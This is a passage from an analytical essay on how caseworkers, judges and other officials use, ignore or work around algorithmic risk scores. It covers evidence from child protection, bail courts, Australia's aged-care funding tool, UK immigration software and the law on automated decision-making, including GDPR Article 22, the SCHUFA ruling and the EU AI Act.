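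The researchers found only two cases in which a score changed the decision. In both, the team had planned to close the report before seeing a high score. The first case involved suspected physical abuse. After a score of 16, a caseworker urged colleagues to reconsider cuts that might have come from scratching. The second involved alleged sexual abuse of a child who already had an open case. After a score of 20, the team contacted the colleagues handling that case and proposed a joint investigation. Only some of the teams could see scores, so these two changes came from fewer than 207 reports.

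Eiermann and colleagues also checked whether teams investigated high-scoring reports more often than low-scoring ones. They found no association (−0.02 in the log-odds of investigation per point, standard error 0.04) and took this as confirmation that scores rarely changed decisions. The confirmation is fairly weak, because the result is also compatible with teams investigating 50% of reports that scored 5 and 64% of those that scored 15. Teams also closed some reports because the family already had a social worker. Families with long histories are more likely to have one and also tend to score high, so these closures could have hidden some of the scores' influence.

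### Caseworkers who say they use both

For *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow (2021) interviewed 13 people in children's services in Britain and the United States about three tools. Nine combined the tool with their own judgement, which Snow calls "artificing". Five ignored it and one deferred to it. Some people fell into more than one group.

This seems to conflict with the Douglas County study, but Snow counted people as combining the two if they were willing to reconsider a decision because of the tool, even if they rarely changed one. One said a score of 20 on a case they had meant to close would make them look at it again, though perhaps not change their mind. Many of the Douglas County caseworkers could probably have said the same.

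People who combined the tool with their own judgement generally understood what data it used, accepted that human judgement has limits and thought the tool added something. Many had also been able to suggest improvements, and found that the tool usually confirmed what they expected. Snow found the opposite on all five points among people who ignored the tool. For instance, two people using the same tool both knew that its data were out of date. One complained repeatedly, saw no change and started ignoring the tool. The other joined a pilot project to improve the data and kept using the tool to choose which children to discuss, then gave partner organisations two weeks to send current information about them.

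Some of these conditions may be effects of whether people use the tool, rather than causes. For example, someone who has decided that a tool is worthless has no reason to learn how it works. The last condition is also a problem for anyone who hopes to improve decisions, because people who accept a tool when it agrees with them will accept it most readily where it would change their decisions least.

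Snow's only example of deference came from a participant who had denied relying on the tool. The participant had said that even five warning flags wouldn't be what guided her decision. Snow then described a hypothetical case in which a child had five flags, but the caseworker's own contact with the child had raised no concerns. The participant said she would investigate immediately, though Snow points out that she may just have been cautious. Nobody in the study said they would go against their own judgement and leave a child alone because of a low score.

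Five of the 13 people were not yet using the tool at work, so they described what they expected to do. The sample is also too small to settle whether experience matters. Snow found no link between years of experience and how people used the tools, but *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of a child-abuse hotline, found that newer workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool was introduced.

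### Citing the score after the decision

Judges can also use a score to explain their decisions, which they have to do in public. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, an American Bar Foundation study, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large American criminal courts and watched about 50 hours of bail hearings in one of them. The judges felt pressure to get through long lists of cases, to protect the public while imposing the least restrictive conditions, and to stay out of the newspapers. They used scores selectively to deal with each of these pressures.

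Like the caseworkers, one judge found scores most useful when they were very high or very low. Another relied on them most when he had no time to read the file. A third advised following the tool if you already planned to release the defendant on a promise to return, but said you sometimes had to depart from it in other cases. A judge who follows this advice will have many decisions on record that match the recommendation, even though she had made up her mind before consulting it.

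Many of the hearings Esthappan watched began with the judge announcing that a "statistically validated risk assessment" guided the day's decisions. When the score conflicted with their decision, judges said "despite the risk score" and gave a brief reason. One judge had complained in her interview that the tool did not account for high-capacity gun magazines. Several months later, Esthappan saw her interrupt a defence lawyer who was citing his client's low score and order the client detained because he had carried a high-capacity magazine.

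Judges also use scores to deflect blame. Judge Hall, as Esthappan calls him, admitted that he sometimes cited the score to justify a decision the victim didn't want. If the victim wanted the defendant locked up, he could say that the statute and the score had guided him. His account directly supports the theory that a recommendation protects judges from blame, but it doesn't show whether the score changed his decisions. Hall may have set bonds he would otherwise have been afraid to set, in which case the score influenced him without changing his view of the defendant. Or he may have set the same bonds as before and only found a better way to explain them.

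A trial could test whether judges cite the score to justify decisions they would have made anyway, or whether being able to cite it makes them more lenient. It would randomly hide the score, as in Wisconsin, and record what judges say. The first explanation would fit if judges without the score made the same decisions and gave other reasons, and the second would fit if they set harsher terms.

Some judges may be following scores they doubt. In a 2019 national survey that Esthappan cites, 79% of judges said they always or often made decisions consistent with the tool's recommendations, but only 63% said they always or often agreed with its scores. So at least 16% often made the recommended decision without often agreeing with the score. They may have wanted protection from blame, or reached the same decisions for their own reasons.

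Esthappan concludes that judges mainly used scores to justify harsh decisions, and that the tools therefore give judges more discretion. The interviews are better evidence that judges used scores selectively than that they used them to be harsh, since Hall's example was of a judge resisting a demand for detention. Esthappan also accepts that the study doesn't systematically measure how judges' use of scores affects who goes free.

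An agency can also use a score to hide a conflict between its aims. American child-protection agencies must both protect children and keep families together, and these aims often conflict. *Protecting Children, Preserving Families* (Scherz, 2011) argues that older risk tools gave no clear direction on how to resolve the conflict, but looked technical enough to hide it.

### Judges who ignored the tool

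Judges in Pennsylvania had little use for their risk assessment tool, even to justify their decisions. Since July 2020, the state has had a Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, which adds up points for factors such as age and past convictions to help judges find people who could receive an alternative sentence. Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 judges in five counties about the tool for *Ghosting the Machine*. Only two regularly consulted it, and neither could remember a case where it had affected what they did.

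The version of the tool that reached judges gave them very little information. After more than 100 mostly hostile public comments, the state's sentencing commission removed the parts that critics disliked most, including the score. Judges now see "Additional Information" if the defendant is low-risk or high-risk, and "NA" otherwise. "Additional Information" is a suggestion to order a background report, which might lead to a different sentence. But the judges had settled habits about when to order reports, and nearly half didn't find the reports helpful.

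Many also knew very little about the tool. Several asked Pruss to show them where it appeared on the sentencing form. One didn't believe the county used it and phoned a supervising judge during the interview to check. The commission had planned six months of training, but the pandemic disrupted it.

Ignoring the tool could be sensible. A report can take 60 days or more, so a judge who followed the recommendation for a low-risk defendant might keep him in jail longer than his sentence would have lasted.

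Pruss argues that these practical problems explain the judges' behaviour better than distrust of algorithms does. Good evidence for this is that even the four judges who strongly supported risk tools made little use of this one, and only one of them consulted it regularly. Most of the 15 judges wanted more data when they sentenced people, but not the data this tool provided.

Pruss also uses the result to help argue against risk assessment tools in general, on the ground that they cost a lot and have not shown benefits. The Pennsylvania evidence can't support much of that argument. Judges there received two words that could mean either low or high risk, so their indifference is weak evidence of how judges respond to a score and a recommendation to release.

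Other judges have resisted tools because they felt threatened. *Algorithms in practice* (Christin, 2017) compared courts with web newsrooms and found that staff in both used algorithms differently from how managers intended, a gap Christin calls "decoupling". Staff in both places put off using the tools, manipulated them or openly criticised them. According to Esthappan's summary, judges in one southern county effectively ignored risk scores because they thought the scores were a way to monitor them and devalue their skills.

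Brayne and Christin (2021), in *Technologies of Crime Prediction*, found similar fears among police officers and legal professionals. These fears need a different remedy from the problems in Pennsylvania. A court could reassure worried judges by promising not to use the tool to rate their performance, but that promise wouldn't help a judge who can't find the recommendation on the form.

The Douglas County caseworkers showed no such resentment, even though they rarely changed their minds. Eiermann and colleagues suggest this is because caseworkers have weaker positions and shorter careers than judges, or because the tool was still too new to seem threatening.

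### Changing the answers

An official who can't openly reject a score may be able to change it. Brayne and Christin found that some people obscured or distorted the data entered into the tools. Esthappan cites research in which court staff adjusted risk assessment answers until the results matched their own opinion, a practice known as "criteria tinkering". Polish caseworkers could do much the same when they chose answers for the job-centre software.

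UConn Today's *Too Hot or Too Cold?* describes a study in which some child-protection workers in one state manipulated the risk assessment too. The tool also led workers to escalate cases they probably would not have judged risky themselves. The researcher, Feely, partly blames the lack of guidance on how to combine a numerical score with clinical judgement, which left workers to either accept the score or change it.

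How easily staff can do this depends on the tool. Three of the four courts in Esthappan's study used interview answers about things like work or education, and one of the tools also scored the defendant's attitudes. An interviewer could easily mark an attitude one point higher or lower. A tool that uses only age and criminal records leaves much less room for this, although someone still has to read the records.

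Staff who change an answer may be fixing a mistake rather than cheating. An agency could get some idea of which it is by checking whether staff change answers equally often before and after they see the score, and whether the later changes usually move the score in the direction they wanted.

The judge may never know that someone has adjusted the answers. If a pretrial officer thinks a defendant is dangerous and fills in the form accordingly, the judge sees a high score that seems to come from a neutral formula. The court's records will then show that the judge followed the tool, even though she was really agreeing with the officer. Brayne and Christin argue that this is how predictive tools move discretion to less visible parts of an organisation, where it is harder to hold anyone accountable. Some judges seem aware of how much the scores depend on the officers. In Esthappan's study, judges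 were more sceptical of the scores in the county where they hardly knew the people who prepared them.

### Whether officials notice the influence

People can be wrong about their own behaviour. Nine of Pruss's 15 judges remarked that judges don't like anyone telling them what to do, but none of the nine thought this applied to them. Participants in Green and Chen's experiments seemed unaware that scores had made them weigh risk differently. Transcripts avoid some of these problems, but they contain only what people say aloud and could miss influence that occurs before anyone looks at the score. Douglas County caseworkers often guessed the score before seeing it, and one team worried that a supervisor might reverse its decision to close a report "because of the score". Such a team might investigate more high-scoring families without seeming to change its mind.

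The people who agree to take part may also be unusual. Pruss approached 86 judges to get 15 interviews, and thinks those who agreed probably knew more about risk tools than most. In Douglas County, the caseworkers knew researchers were recording them. Each study covers only a few workplaces.

We can check some of what officials say against measured effects. The two agree in Pennsylvania, where the sentencing commission found that judges ordered background reports no more often after the tool arrived. They agree less clearly in Virginia. According to Pruss, judges there differed widely in their opinions of the state's tool and in whether they followed it, and *Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2020) also describes judges who fail to use it. Yet Stevenson and Doleac found that sentences moved with the scores, at least for a while. That average effect could have come from a minority of judges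 who followed the tool closely, or from a larger number who followed it a little without noticing.

In child protection, trial results support the caseworkers' claim that they mainly attend to extreme scores. According to Eiermann and colleagues, a randomised trial in Douglas County by Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman suggests that teams with access to scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports. Both of the changed decisions in the transcripts went in that direction. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a larger trial in Northampton County, covering 4,752 children referred to the agency. When supervisors saw the score, children at the highest predicted risk were more likely to get services or go into foster care, while little changed for lower-risk children. Later reports of maltreatment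 also fell, which is evidence that such tools can bring some benefit.

Low scores may influence decisions more than caseworkers' conversations suggest. *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) studied 121 counties and found that investigators confirmed maltreatment about 1% less often after agencies adopted risk models. The decrease was concentrated among relatively low-risk children. Investigators decide whether to confirm maltreatment at a later stage than the decision made in the Douglas County meetings, and an investigator who has visited a family may be more willing to accept a low score than a team that has only read a report.

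An effect can also be large enough to matter but too small for officials to notice. In the Wisconsin trial, the recommendation changed about 5 decisions in every 100. For a judge who decided 20 cases in a day, that would be about one changed decision, probably in a close case. If a researcher asked her that evening whether the tool affected her decisions, she could honestly say that it rarely did.

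## Public systems that left little room to disagree

The Douglas County caseworkers could close a report with a score of 19 if they thought the score was wrong. In Australia, by contrast, an official who assesses an elderly person for home care interviews the person and enters the answers in a program, which determines how much care the government will fund. The official can't change the amount, even if she thinks it is far too low.

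An agency can also let staff disagree with a recommendation but make it harder to do so. Critics say that the British Home Office has done this by requiring reasons only from staff who reject a recommendation, and that the US Social Security Administration has done it by leaving lawful options off the screen.

### An algorithm that assessors can't overrule

Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool became mandatory in November 2025 as part of a new home-care programme called Support at Home. An assessor records the person's mobility, cognition, daily living and wider circumstances. The tool scores the answers and applies rules to put the person in one of eight funding classes, according to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*. The lowest class is worth A$10,731 a year and the highest A$78,106. A mistake of one class can raise or lower someone's funding by about A$5,300 to A$20,000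 a year, according to expert commentary in Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*.

Accounts differ slightly on whether assessors may ever change the result. Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, says they can't, even when they believe on clinical grounds that it is wrong. Healthed says they can in a few predefined circumstances. In both accounts, assessors have no general power to correct a bad result.

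Assessors can still change the answers they enter. An assessor who thinks a man needs more help than the tool has given him could go back and describe his walking as worse than it is. Researchers have found the same "criteria tinkering" in American courts. The man might get the care he needs, but his file would then contain a false description of his health.

In May 2025, a few months before the programme began, official guidance allowed assessors to accept or adjust the tool's results (HelloCare, 2025). The government had decided to remove that power about a year earlier, in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, according to Senate inquiry evidence reported in The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. The guidance may have been correct at the time, since the ban took effect only on 1 November 2025, but it would have misled anyone who read it to prepare for the new programme.

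The government wanted the algorithm to give consistent results to thousands of people. That is a reasonable aim, given how often the Harris County magistrates disagreed about similar defendants. Angelova and colleagues also found that most judges made worse decisions than an algorithm when they could override it. But those researchers could check the algorithm's choices against what defendants went on to do. According to the commentary in Hindustan Times, there is no public evidence that anyone has tested whether the Australian tool's results match the care people turn out to need. Its designers relied instead on experts' estimates of how much support a person who gave certain answers would need.

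The same commentary says that the tool combines 11 validated questionnaires and that their errors compound. This objection is weaker, because errors in different questionnaires can also partly cancel out. The lack of testing matters more. An advisory tool can be useful even if it is somewhat inaccurate, since the assessor may catch its mistakes. But if she has to accept every result, the agency needs much better evidence that the results are right.

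### Who corrects the mistakes

Without an override, the elderly person or a relative has to notice the mistake and ask the department for a review. Liao reports that the department received 989 such requests in about seven months, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25 under the old system. That is about ten times as many per month.

The increase doesn't show that the tool makes ten times as many mistakes. Under the old system, an assessor who spotted a wrong result could fix it before the person heard about it, so some of the new requests probably replace corrections that didn't appear in the review figures. A new programme with new funding classes may also produce more complaints regardless of the tool, and the number of people assessed may have changed.

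The outcomes of the reviews are more informative. By early June 2026, the department had finalised 606 requests:

- It changed or set aside 132 decisions and upheld 92.
- People withdrew 215 requests.
- Another 102 had no legal standing.

The published breakdown leaves out the remaining 65. Of the 224 decisions that the department either upheld or changed, it changed 59%. We can't apply that figure to everyone the tool has assessed, because people who ask for a review usually have some reason to think the decision is wrong. Still, the department itself often accepted that a decision needed changing. We can't tell from these figures whether the algorithm had handled correct answers badly or the assessor had entered wrong ones. An override would help with the algorithm's mistakes, but better training might do more to reduce assessors' mistakes.

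The 215 withdrawals are hard to interpret, because some people may have got what they wanted another way and others may have given up. The commentary in Hindustan Times describes the process as cumbersome and stressful, and notes that people often don't know why they were given their funding class. An assessor would be much better placed to object, because she has met the person and knows what she entered.

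The government has added some exceptions. In June 2026 it announced a priority route for people with motor neurone disease, because the tool had repeatedly failed to account for how quickly they were getting worse. In July it announced a procedure for assessors to refer wrong results to the department, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which summarises a Guardian report. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027.

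A referral takes more effort than an override, and somebody else decides whether it succeeds. It could also be awkward, because assessors work for the department's contractors, and an assessor who refers many cases is repeatedly telling her employer's client that its system is wrong.

### What the Ombudsman found

Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, investigates complaints about federal agencies. In October 2026 he published a report that found the department's implementation of the tool "unreasonable" and many of its results inappropriate. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports that he wrote that a reasonable person would lack confidence that the system was fair and consistent. He made ten recommendations, including a change to the law to let assessors override the algorithm when it made a mistake.

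Anderson also found that there was no meaningful public explanation of how the tool turned answers into a funding class. According to HelloCare, the department describes the algorithm as a set of rules outlined in the Aged Care Rules 2025 and says it isn't artificial intelligence. Anderson doubted that the department understood the legal framework it had created. So putting an algorithm's rules into law doesn't guarantee that the people it affects, or even the officials who use it, can work out why it gave a certain result.

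According to UA.News, Anderson found that official statements gave the impression that earlier trials and consultations concerned the current model, when they concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. This fits with evidence to a Senate committee, reported by Liao, that nobody had trialled the algorithm before its launch and that the government had not consulted providers or consumer groups before removing the override.

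Other politicians want the override back. A bill by the opposition senator Anne Ruston would let qualified assessors change a result that was wrong in their clinical judgement. It would also require the department to explain in each decision how it had used the tool, and give people assessed since November 2025 a right to reassessment if they believed the algorithm was wrong. In an interim report, a Senate committee has also called for an override, according to *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026). The government has promised the results of an independent review in the first half of 2027.

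How much restoring the override would help depends on assessors' judgement. Anderson found that the department hadn't checked whether all assessors had the clinical qualifications they were supposed to have. My Aged Care's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6* (2026) also allows non-clinical assessors to carry out home support assessments, while clinical assessors can carry out comprehensive ones. A nurse who has examined a patient probably has better grounds for overruling the tool than someone who has only gone through the questions. The government could let clinicians override the tool first and compare their changes with the care that people later need.

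Assessors can get the blame for results they don't control. HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn't replace assessors* (2026) reports that Aged Care Minister Sam Rae told Parliament the algorithm doesn't replace assessors' input and "relies on assessors documenting their advice" first. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports that independent MP Monique Ryan accuses the department of blaming assessors when the tool produces an inappropriate result. An assessor should take responsibility for entering a wrong answer, but she has done nothing wrong if she enters the right answers and the tool still puts a dying man in a low funding class.

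### Giving reasons only for a rejection

The British Home Office uses a program called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend what immigration staff should do next. It applies fixed rules to the department's records, and each rule includes or excludes people who meet certain conditions. Managers can narrow the results. Staff then see the cases in order of priority and accept or reject each recommendation. The Home Office gave this description in a freedom-of-information dispute, which the Information Commissioner's Office decided in its *Decision notice* (2024).

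The Home Office said it encouraged staff to reject any recommendation they thought inappropriate and had no targets for how many they accepted. By its account, the action in an accepted recommendation starts only after someone enters it in the main casework system.

The campaign group Privacy International obtained some of IPIC's training materials after a year of requests. It found that officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. In *Automating the hostile environment*, the group argues that this design pushes staff with targets and backlogs towards accepting whatever the program recommends. The Home Office's defence, as the ICO recorded it, doesn't answer this point, because officials can be encouraged to reject bad advice and still find that rejecting it takes more work than accepting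 it.

Accepting may not be the easier choice overall. An official who accepts has to enter the action in another system and perhaps carry it out, while one who rejects can write a short explanation and move to the next case. If the explanation takes two minutes and the action takes ten, someone who only wanted to save time would reject. The effort of explaining a rejection matters more when someone else carries out the action or when managers count completed actions. The Home Office could show which choice staff find easier by publishing how long they spend on each recommendation and how often they reject one.

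The shorter time for changing an acceptance is harder to defend. A mistaken acceptance may start enforcement against the wrong person, which could do more harm than the delay a mistaken rejection may cause, so one would expect a careful designer to allow more time to correct it. The extra step in the casework system gives staff another chance to stop the action, though someone who has already accepted the recommendation may not look at the case again.

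A reasonable argument for asking staff to explain only their rejections is that these explanations show designers where their rules fail, while explanations of acceptances would teach them little. Kentucky and Poland both had this requirement, but Kentucky's judges, who only had to say a few words, rejected recommendations far more often than Polish caseworkers, who had to type a justification and feared trouble with supervisors. So a duty to explain rejections doesn't by itself stop officials from disagreeing. Its effect depends on how long the explanation takes and what happens to the person who gives it.

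If staff never explain why they accept a recommendation, the Home Office can't tell whether they considered the case. Requiring a reason every time would be tedious, so it could ask for reasons in a random tenth of accepted cases, without telling staff in advance which ones. It already checks a random sample of data from its rules each year.

### What the British regulator decided

The ICO accepted the Home Office's explanation that IPIC only makes recommendations and isn't an automated decision-making tool. But the case was about whether the department could withhold parts of the documents, which the ICO allowed because the details might help people avoid immigration control. The ICO read the user guides but did not watch staff use the program or check how carefully they reviewed its recommendations. The ruling is therefore good evidence of what the Home Office's rules allow, but much weaker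 evidence of what its staff do.

The two sides also disagree about what IPIC recommends. The Home Office said it isn't used to decide whether to grant someone leave to remain, order a removal or set bail conditions, and only recommends which case a caseworker should deal with next. Privacy International says the training materials refer to recommendations about bail conditions, deportations and the EU Settlement Scheme, under which EU citizens apply to stay in Britain after Brexit. Both could be right, since a program might recommend that someone review a migrant's bail conditions without recommending what the conditions should be.

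Even if the Home Office's version is accurate, the recommendation affects people. If an office can handle 100 cases this month and the program ranks a woman's case 20th, she may face enforcement now, when she might otherwise have waited a year. The caseworker who reviews her file could decide everything correctly without having had any say in why it came up.

Many of these people don't know that IPIC exists. Privacy International says that migrants receive no information about how IPIC uses their data, and that thousands have had the wrong name, photograph or immigration status in official records. An elderly Australian can at least ask someone to review the decision she receives, but a migrant whom IPIC selects because of another person's record depends on the caseworker to notice the mistake. A busy caseworker would probably not check the record.

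### Software that limits how officials can reason

The US Social Security Administration pays benefits to people who are too disabled to work. At the first stage of a claim, examiners must use a program called the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT). It takes them through the five steps that the regulations require, using a series of screens and compulsory fields. It doesn't propose an outcome, but at the end it produces a standard document that explains the decision.

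Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, argues that the program's design can still affect who gets benefits. The regulations set the five steps, but the program determines the order in which examiners consider the evidence, the options they see at each stage and the format in which they explain their decisions. If the law allows two ways of analysing a claim and the program supports only one, an examiner will find it hard to use the other.

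Talbert's main example is a change the agency made in version 9.0 of the program so that examiners could no longer "inadvertently" base a decision on Medical-Vocational Rule 204.00, one of the rules for deciding whether a claimant could do other work. The agency did this without changing the regulation or examiners' formal powers.

This example is weaker than it first seems. If examiners had been using the rule by accident, the agency may only have stopped them from making a legal error, and blocking what the law already forbids takes away no discretion. Supporting Talbert's argument requires a case where examiners could properly have used the blocked route and some claimants would have done better by it. Social Security could look for such cases by checking whether old decisions that relied on the rule were lawful and how it decided similar claims after the change.

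Talbert admits that removing the "release" recommendation from the US immigration detention tool is a stronger example, because it eliminated an outcome. But eCAT raises a problem that the immigration example doesn't, because the document it produces becomes a key part of the record that judges read if the claimant appeals. If an examiner thinks a claimant's bad days matter more than her average day, but the program has no place to say so, the judge will see a seemingly complete explanation with no mention of bad days. He can't tell whether the examiner dismissed the point or had nowhere to put it.

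Talbert proposes that agencies sometimes treat such software as a rule, which in the United States usually means giving the public notice and a chance to comment. This would apply if the program was mandatory in decisions about matters such as benefits or liberty, limited which lawful lines of reasoning examiners could use, and shaped the record that courts review. Minor changes to the screens would be exempt, but it would often be hard to tell which changes were minor, since moving a question to an earlier screen could affect how an examiner thinks about everything after it. A simpler safeguard would be a free-text field where examiners could explain reasoning the program didn't allow for, as long as it became part of the record.

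A structured program can also protect claimants. An examiner who has to complete every step can't refuse someone because of a vague impression, and a standard explanation may be easier for a judge to check than a few handwritten lines. Because the program excludes some bad reasons along with good ones, we can't judge whether eCAT is harmful overall without knowing how often each kind would have decided a claim.

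### Disagreement that leaves no trace

The Australian and American agencies kept an official in the process but made some disagreements invisible. If an Australian assessor thinks a result is wrong but does nothing further, the decision looks the same as one she supports. In the American program, an argument that doesn't fit the screens may never be recorded.

Mistakes also mainly harm someone other than the official. The official saves a few minutes by accepting a bad result, while the person affected may lose care worth thousands of dollars or face enforcement because of a wrong record. That person usually knows less than the official about how the result was produced. Agencies could reduce this imbalance by making it as quick for officials to disagree with a result as to accept it, which would cost much less than hearing more appeals.

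Agencies may then cite the official's presence as a reason not to add safeguards. White House policy from 2025 requires extra protections when an AI system's output is "a principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) reports that the US Department of Homeland Security has said several of its tools fall outside this category because staff don't fully rely on them. Froude replies that people can't review an AI system's output independently, because they can't unsee it.

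That is too strong as a general claim. Pennsylvania's judges received their tool's output but hardly noticed it. Froude has a better argument about tools that select what officials look at. Surveillance towers on the US border send an alert when their software detects what is probably a person, and agents decide whether to go. Agents can ignore a false alert, but they can't watch the whole border themselves, so if the software misses someone, they have no alert to disagree with. IPIC's priority list has the same effect on a case near the bottom.

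### Why scandals are a poor sample

Most of what we know about such systems comes from complaints, campaigns and official inquiries. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is well known because families suffered and the government resigned. Offices where caseworkers routinely correct their software are unlikely to prompt an inquiry. We can therefore learn from the known cases how a design might stop officials from disagreeing, but not how often it does.

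Studying only the scandals can also make a common feature look like a cause. Suppose 100 agencies have recommendation systems and five of them end in scandal. If all five agencies required officials to give reasons only when they rejected a recommendation, that rule would look dangerous. But if 90 of the other 95 agencies had the same rule, it would barely help predict which agencies would have a scandal. To learn more, researchers would have to choose agencies before anyone knew how their systems would turn out, and collect the same records from all of them.

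The lack of a scandal isn't good evidence that a system works. The Australian tool's problems became public partly because elderly people had relatives, advocates and members of parliament who complained for them. If a program wrongly puts a migrant near the top of an enforcement list, she may never learn that a program was involved, so she can't complain about it.

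## What the law counts as a human decision

The Home Office's claim that IPIC only makes recommendations matters legally because people in Britain and the European Union have special rights when a computer makes an important decision about them by itself, and they lose some of those rights if an official played a real part in it. Legislators and courts have therefore had to settle how much an official must do before a decision counts as human. American courts have also considered how much weight a judge may give a risk score. These laws and rulings show how much influence legislators and courts will accept from a recommendation, but they don't show how officials behave.

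### The word "solely"

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect her in a similarly significant way. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises them and provides safeguards. A benefits office will usually need such a law. Most police and criminal-court work comes under a separate directive with a similar restriction.

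If "solely" were taken literally, an agency could easily get around it by having a clerk click "confirm" on every refusal. European regulators tried to prevent this in their guidelines. According to *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's councils, the guidelines require human involvement to be more than "a token gesture" and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

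An Austrian case gives some idea of what a court will accept. The country's public employment service developed a program called AMAS to estimate job seekers' chances of finding work. It planned to make advisers use the program from January 2021, according to *Ro 2021/04/0010* (2023), a judgment of Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof. The data protection authority banned AMAS in 2020. After several rounds of litigation, a federal court overturned the ban in September 2025 because advisers kept meaningful authority and could override the program, as PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports. According to Shoosmiths, the safeguards that counted in the service's favour included training advisers to make their own assessments, routinely checking results, keeping records, discussing the outcome with the job seeker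 and offering an independent review.

These safeguards are sensible, but caseworkers in Polish job centres could also override their software, and they hardly ever did. The Austrian ban came before advisers were due to start using AMAS routinely, so the court probably had little evidence of how often they would disagree with it. If the advisers had behaved like the Polish caseworkers, the program could have settled nearly every case under the rules the court approved.

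Regulators have an easier task when nobody reviews the decision. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber. Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers* reports that between 2018 and 2022, the company's software automatically deactivated drivers' accounts when it detected possible fraud or low customer ratings. Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making* explains that the authority said any human review had to be effective and capable of changing the outcome. Uber has changed its practices and appealed the fine.

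A fine of that size gives other organisations a strong reason to add a human reviewer. Shoosmiths says the prohibition itself also encourages organisations to design a significant human role into their systems so that Article 22 doesn't apply. Whether this protects anyone depends on what the reviewer does.

### A score that counts as the decision

Article 22 can also apply when a person at another organisation makes the final decision. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the decisions.

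In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it. For Article 22 to apply, the court said, there must be a decision, automated processing alone must produce it, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay a loan, which SCHUFA's computers did automatically. The effect was significant enough because, as a German court had found, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

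They also worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its method, and the bank usually couldn't explain it because it didn't know how the score worked.

The ruling means that a prediction can count as a decision even if it comes with no recommendation and someone else has the formal power to ignore it. A 2023 commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog found it less clear that a SCHUFA score is a decision. One difficulty is that the same score would be a decision when one bank relies on it heavily and only information when another gives it little weight. SCHUFA would have to know how much its customers rely on its scores to know whether it is breaking the law.

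The evidence that banks nearly always refuse people with low scores has the same weakness as an adherence rate, because the banks might have refused many of them anyway, for instance because their incomes were too low. The Court of Justice accepted the German court's finding that low scores led to the refusals, so it didn't need to consider this possibility. A national court that wanted to apply the test carefully would need evidence of what lenders do without the score.

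The ruling applies less clearly to an agency that runs its own program and also makes the final decision. Such an agency can't claim that another organisation holds the explanation, so the gap that worried the judges would be smaller. But if its staff refuse nearly everyone the program marks for refusal, the program affects applicants as strongly as SCHUFA's score affected OQ. The Austrian employment service won its case almost two years after the SCHUFA ruling, which suggests courts won't treat every official score as a decision.

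### Automation bias in the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply "high-risk" systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, and override or stop them. The design must also help these people remain aware of what the article calls "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a system, particularly one that gives recommendations. High-risk uses include deciding who is eligible for public benefits, assessing the risk that someone will reoffend, and helping judges apply the law. Article 14 was due to apply to these uses from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed it to 2 December 2027.

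Knowing about a bias may do little to correct it, since the warnings tested on American jurors changed their estimates but not their bail decisions. The power to override the system is more useful, but only if the official has time to use it.

The Act may also leave out some of the most important tools. It generally doesn't cover programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people, so a simple points checklist could fall outside it. Kentucky's checklist was about as simple as such tools get, and adding a recommendation to it changed many decisions. Article 6 makes a further exception for some systems that don't materially influence the outcome, such as those that only do preparatory work, unless they profile people. Material influence is close to the right test, but the supplier has to apply it before selling the system, when nobody has yet measured how it influences the officials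 who will use it.

### Meaningful human involvement in Britain

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied in full since 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone assessing whether there was meaningful involvement must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone or predict their behaviour.

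Article 22B still restricts automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records or ethnic origin. In most other cases, a public authority may now fully automate an important decision if it provides the safeguards in Article 22C. It must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, describes this as a change "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

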